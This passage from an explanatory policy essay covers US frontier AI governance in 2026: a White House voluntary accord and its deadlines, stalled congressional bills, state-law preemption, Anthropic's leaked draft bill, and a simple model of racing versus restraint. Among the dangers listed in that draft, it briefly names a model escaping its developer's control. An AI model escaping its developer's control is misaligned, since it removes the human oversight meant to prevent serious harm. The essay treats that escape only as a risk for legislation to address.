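| December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping the accord |

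The last promise is the weakest, because the companies commit only that they "will aim to" have the committee meet. That is the White House's wording, as quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

A deadline makes a breach easier to see, though a company that misses it faces no consequences unless somebody responds. On 1 January anyone can ask whether Meta has hired an outside auditor, and the answer will be yes or no, much as voters could count Roosevelt's terms. The standards due at the end of January are harder to judge, since a company could meet the deadline with very low standards.

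Audits act as a sanction only if their findings reach someone who will act on them. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, whereas the nuclear industry's inspectors could go to a federal regulator. The task force could fill the regulator's role if the auditors reported to it, but none of the four commitments requires them to.

The administration could still punish a company informally, for example by giving government contracts to its rivals. Companies that want those contracts will probably take the deadlines seriously. But this threat depends on the president's continuing interest, and the administration could also punish a company that had annoyed him for unrelated reasons.

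The accord may unintentionally expose companies to some legal risk. A company that falsely said it had hired an auditor could face a deception claim of the kind California has already brought against OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission is the obvious federal agency to bring such a claim, but Duball noticed that Trump left it out when he named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Private lawsuits may matter more. In its draft prospectus for a public share offering, Anthropic warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Those claims would concern harm done by its products, though, and a company could break every promise in the accord without harming anyone.

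### One objection in the Senate

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 failed to pass the Senate on 29 September. Its sponsor, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Two days later, Warner said he would keep trying but expected Congress to be away until after the 3 November elections.

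After Cruz objected, Warner could still pursue the bill through the ordinary process, which takes time on the Senate floor and usually requires 60 votes. Senators sometimes request unanimous consent expecting to be refused, because an opponent then has to object in public. The objection therefore shows that one senator was willing to block the bill publicly, but it is little evidence of how the other 99 would have voted.

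Warner had introduced a separate bill, the *Secure A.I. Development Act*, in July. It would require companies to give the National Security Agency a frontier model's weights at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. A company that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for every day the model remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). That is about 0.2% of daily sales for a developer selling $20 billion a year, so such a developer could easily afford to stay on the market if it faced only the minimum fine. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), a page that tracks science legislation, lists no co-sponsors.

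The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, has support from both parties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July after publishing a draft called the Great American AI Act in June. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to be open about their safety work, accept independent evaluation and report serious incidents. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he had backed the June draft so that it could become a better bill, and credited researchers and civil society groups with improving it.

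*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) describes the risks it covers in almost the same words as California's SB 53, including an exemption for the federal government's own lawful activity. Its sponsors therefore copied a state law that had itself copied the companies' voluntary practice.

A stronger September draft from Senate negotiators would have legally required AI companies to take reasonable precautions against harm (a duty of care) and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft came closest to a pause that someone other than the developer could enforce. It would also have overridden state AI laws.

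None of the bills had much time left before the elections. In mid-September, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. A day later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged the chance of action before the elections "essentially shut". By the morning of 29 September, bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled, the same reporters wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. The talks stalled before Trump met with the companies, so the signing of the accord can't have been the cause, though it may have made the talks harder to revive.

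Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and the sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### Overriding state laws

The argument over preemption began before the accord. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order with a similar aim. In it he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money, and asked his advisers to draft a law that would override many state rules. The order could not cancel a state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order.

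The administration did little to replace the state duties with federal ones. Executive Order 14409 set up a government review of frontier models before release, but companies take part voluntarily. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that this oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

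Members of Congress have mostly offered preemption of state laws as one half of a bargain. The June House draft would have suspended state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. States were still adding laws at the time. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois legislators had just passed a frontier safety bill.

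In June, OpenAI proposed a different approach in its blueprint for a federal law. Under what it called "reverse federalism", Congress would codify recent and pending state laws (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The effect would depend on whether Congress copied the strictest state rules or the mildest. If it adopted SB 53 and barred the states from going further, developers would have one set of rules to follow, and New York could no longer make its own rules more detailed.

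### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In February the company had argued that it could not hold back alone, so its proposal for a common rule helps show how much restraint it would accept if the same rule applied to its rivals.

The draft would let the government block a model only if the danger were foreseeable and imminent, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The danger would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

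The figures match those in California's SB 53, which uses them to define the disasters that a developer must plan for. Anthropic's draft would instead make them part of what the government has to prove before it can stop anything, whereas Anthropic's old policy had put the burden of proof on the company. With test results as ambiguous as Anthropic's, a government lawyer would often struggle to show a judge that a catastrophe was imminent.

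Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the companies' models. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The evaluator would have to report an imminent risk to the government within 72 hours, while the White House accord doesn't require a warning to the government. Evaluators would not need a licence, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The same could happen with the auditors that companies hire under the accord.

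Shakeel Hashim, writing in the publication Transformer, judged the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act because evaluators could certify themselves and a model would be much harder to block. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had also criticised OpenAI's reading of its framework, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

Critics also objected to the draft's preemption of state laws. It would override some state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not laws on child safety or civil rights. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require disclosure and incident reporting, so a broad reading would override much of both laws. Anthropic told lawmakers that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Changing that clause would protect the state laws but leave the high standard for blocking a model in place.

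The draft is mixed evidence about Anthropic's motives. The company proposed legal duties that would bind its competitors as well as itself, as a sincere believer in its February argument would. But it did not propose making its old pause commitment compulsory for everyone, although a common rule would have removed its main stated reason for dropping the commitment. Anthropic may have thought Congress would never pass such a rule, and it may also have preferred not to be bound by one.

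### Promises or a statute

Trump argues that voluntary controls balance progress with safety. He also told reporters that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to examine them, yet the accord he had just signed relies on outside auditors to do so. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

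Speed is an advantage of the voluntary route. The accord's first deadlines fall about three months after the signing, while Congress has debated AI bills for years. The companies can change their controls as they learn, without waiting for new legislation. The accord also corrects one fault of the 2023 commitments, which nobody was assigned to monitor. But it can't bind a company that decides the promise has become too burdensome, which was the problem with Anthropic's pause.

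Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, wants Congress to set AI safety rules before something "horrifying" happens, he said in an interview reported by Grube (2026) in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks, because the public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions. In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

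Some developers add that a common rule would make restraint affordable. The earlier model of rival firms shows how. When racing alone paid 9, a firm with *δ* = 0.6 earned 10.5 by racing and 7.5 by lasting restraint. Suppose a law fined a firm *F* in every round in which it raced. Those fines would have a present value of *F*/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5*F*, so racing would be worth

10.5 − 2.5*F*.

Restraint is at least as good as racing once *F* reaches 1.2. The firm would still have to trust its rival, because it ends up with −4 if it holds back and the rival races. If *F* were above 6, restraint would be the better choice in every round whatever the rival did, so trust would no longer matter. Under the accord, *F* is whatever embarrassment or official displeasure a company expects, which could be close to zero.

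The model depends on the law reaching every rival. A federal statute would have little hold over developers in China, so it would answer the argument about competition only where the competitors operate in the United States. Some campaigners want an international agreement partly for that reason. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the Center for AI Safety's newsletter on the accord, also introduced Team Human, a public movement demanding such an agreement.

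### Who could block a law, and who would pay for it

A bill in Congress can be blocked at many points. Committee chairs can refuse to take it up, and Cruz chairs the Senate committee that handles most AI legislation. 41 senators can usually prevent a vote. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson largely decides what reaches the floor. He told reporters that fast-moving technology and "elusive" consensus had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete.

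The president is a further obstacle because he can veto a bill, though not a constitutional amendment. According to Duball, Trump opposes federal AI legislation. But his December 2025 order asked for a law to override state laws, so he might sign a bill that did little else. If he vetoed a stricter bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of both houses to pass it, the same majority that Congress needed for the amendment in 1947. They would not need state legislatures to ratify it, which took four years for the amendment.

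The amendment also restricted nobody then in office, since Congress exempted Truman and the limit applied to future presidents. A frontier AI law, by contrast, would immediately restrict a few very rich companies that can hire lobbyists and whose executives meet the president.

Congress could not easily copy Truman's exemption. Exempting him did little to weaken the limit because he would leave office within a few years anyway, whereas an exempt company could keep developing models indefinitely. A law that spared the existing developers would not cover the models that worry its supporters most. Legislators could exempt models already on sale, or delay the law's start by a year or two, but developers might release several new generations of models in that time.

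Sponsors have instead offered preemption of state laws as a concession. It would make a federal law more attractive to the companies it binds, because they would no longer have to follow different rules in California, New York and perhaps Illinois. Truman's exemption took no existing protection away from Americans, since no legal limit on presidential terms existed in 1947, but preemption would remove state laws that already bind developers or soon will. A weak federal statute could therefore leave developers with fewer legal duties than if Congress had done nothing.
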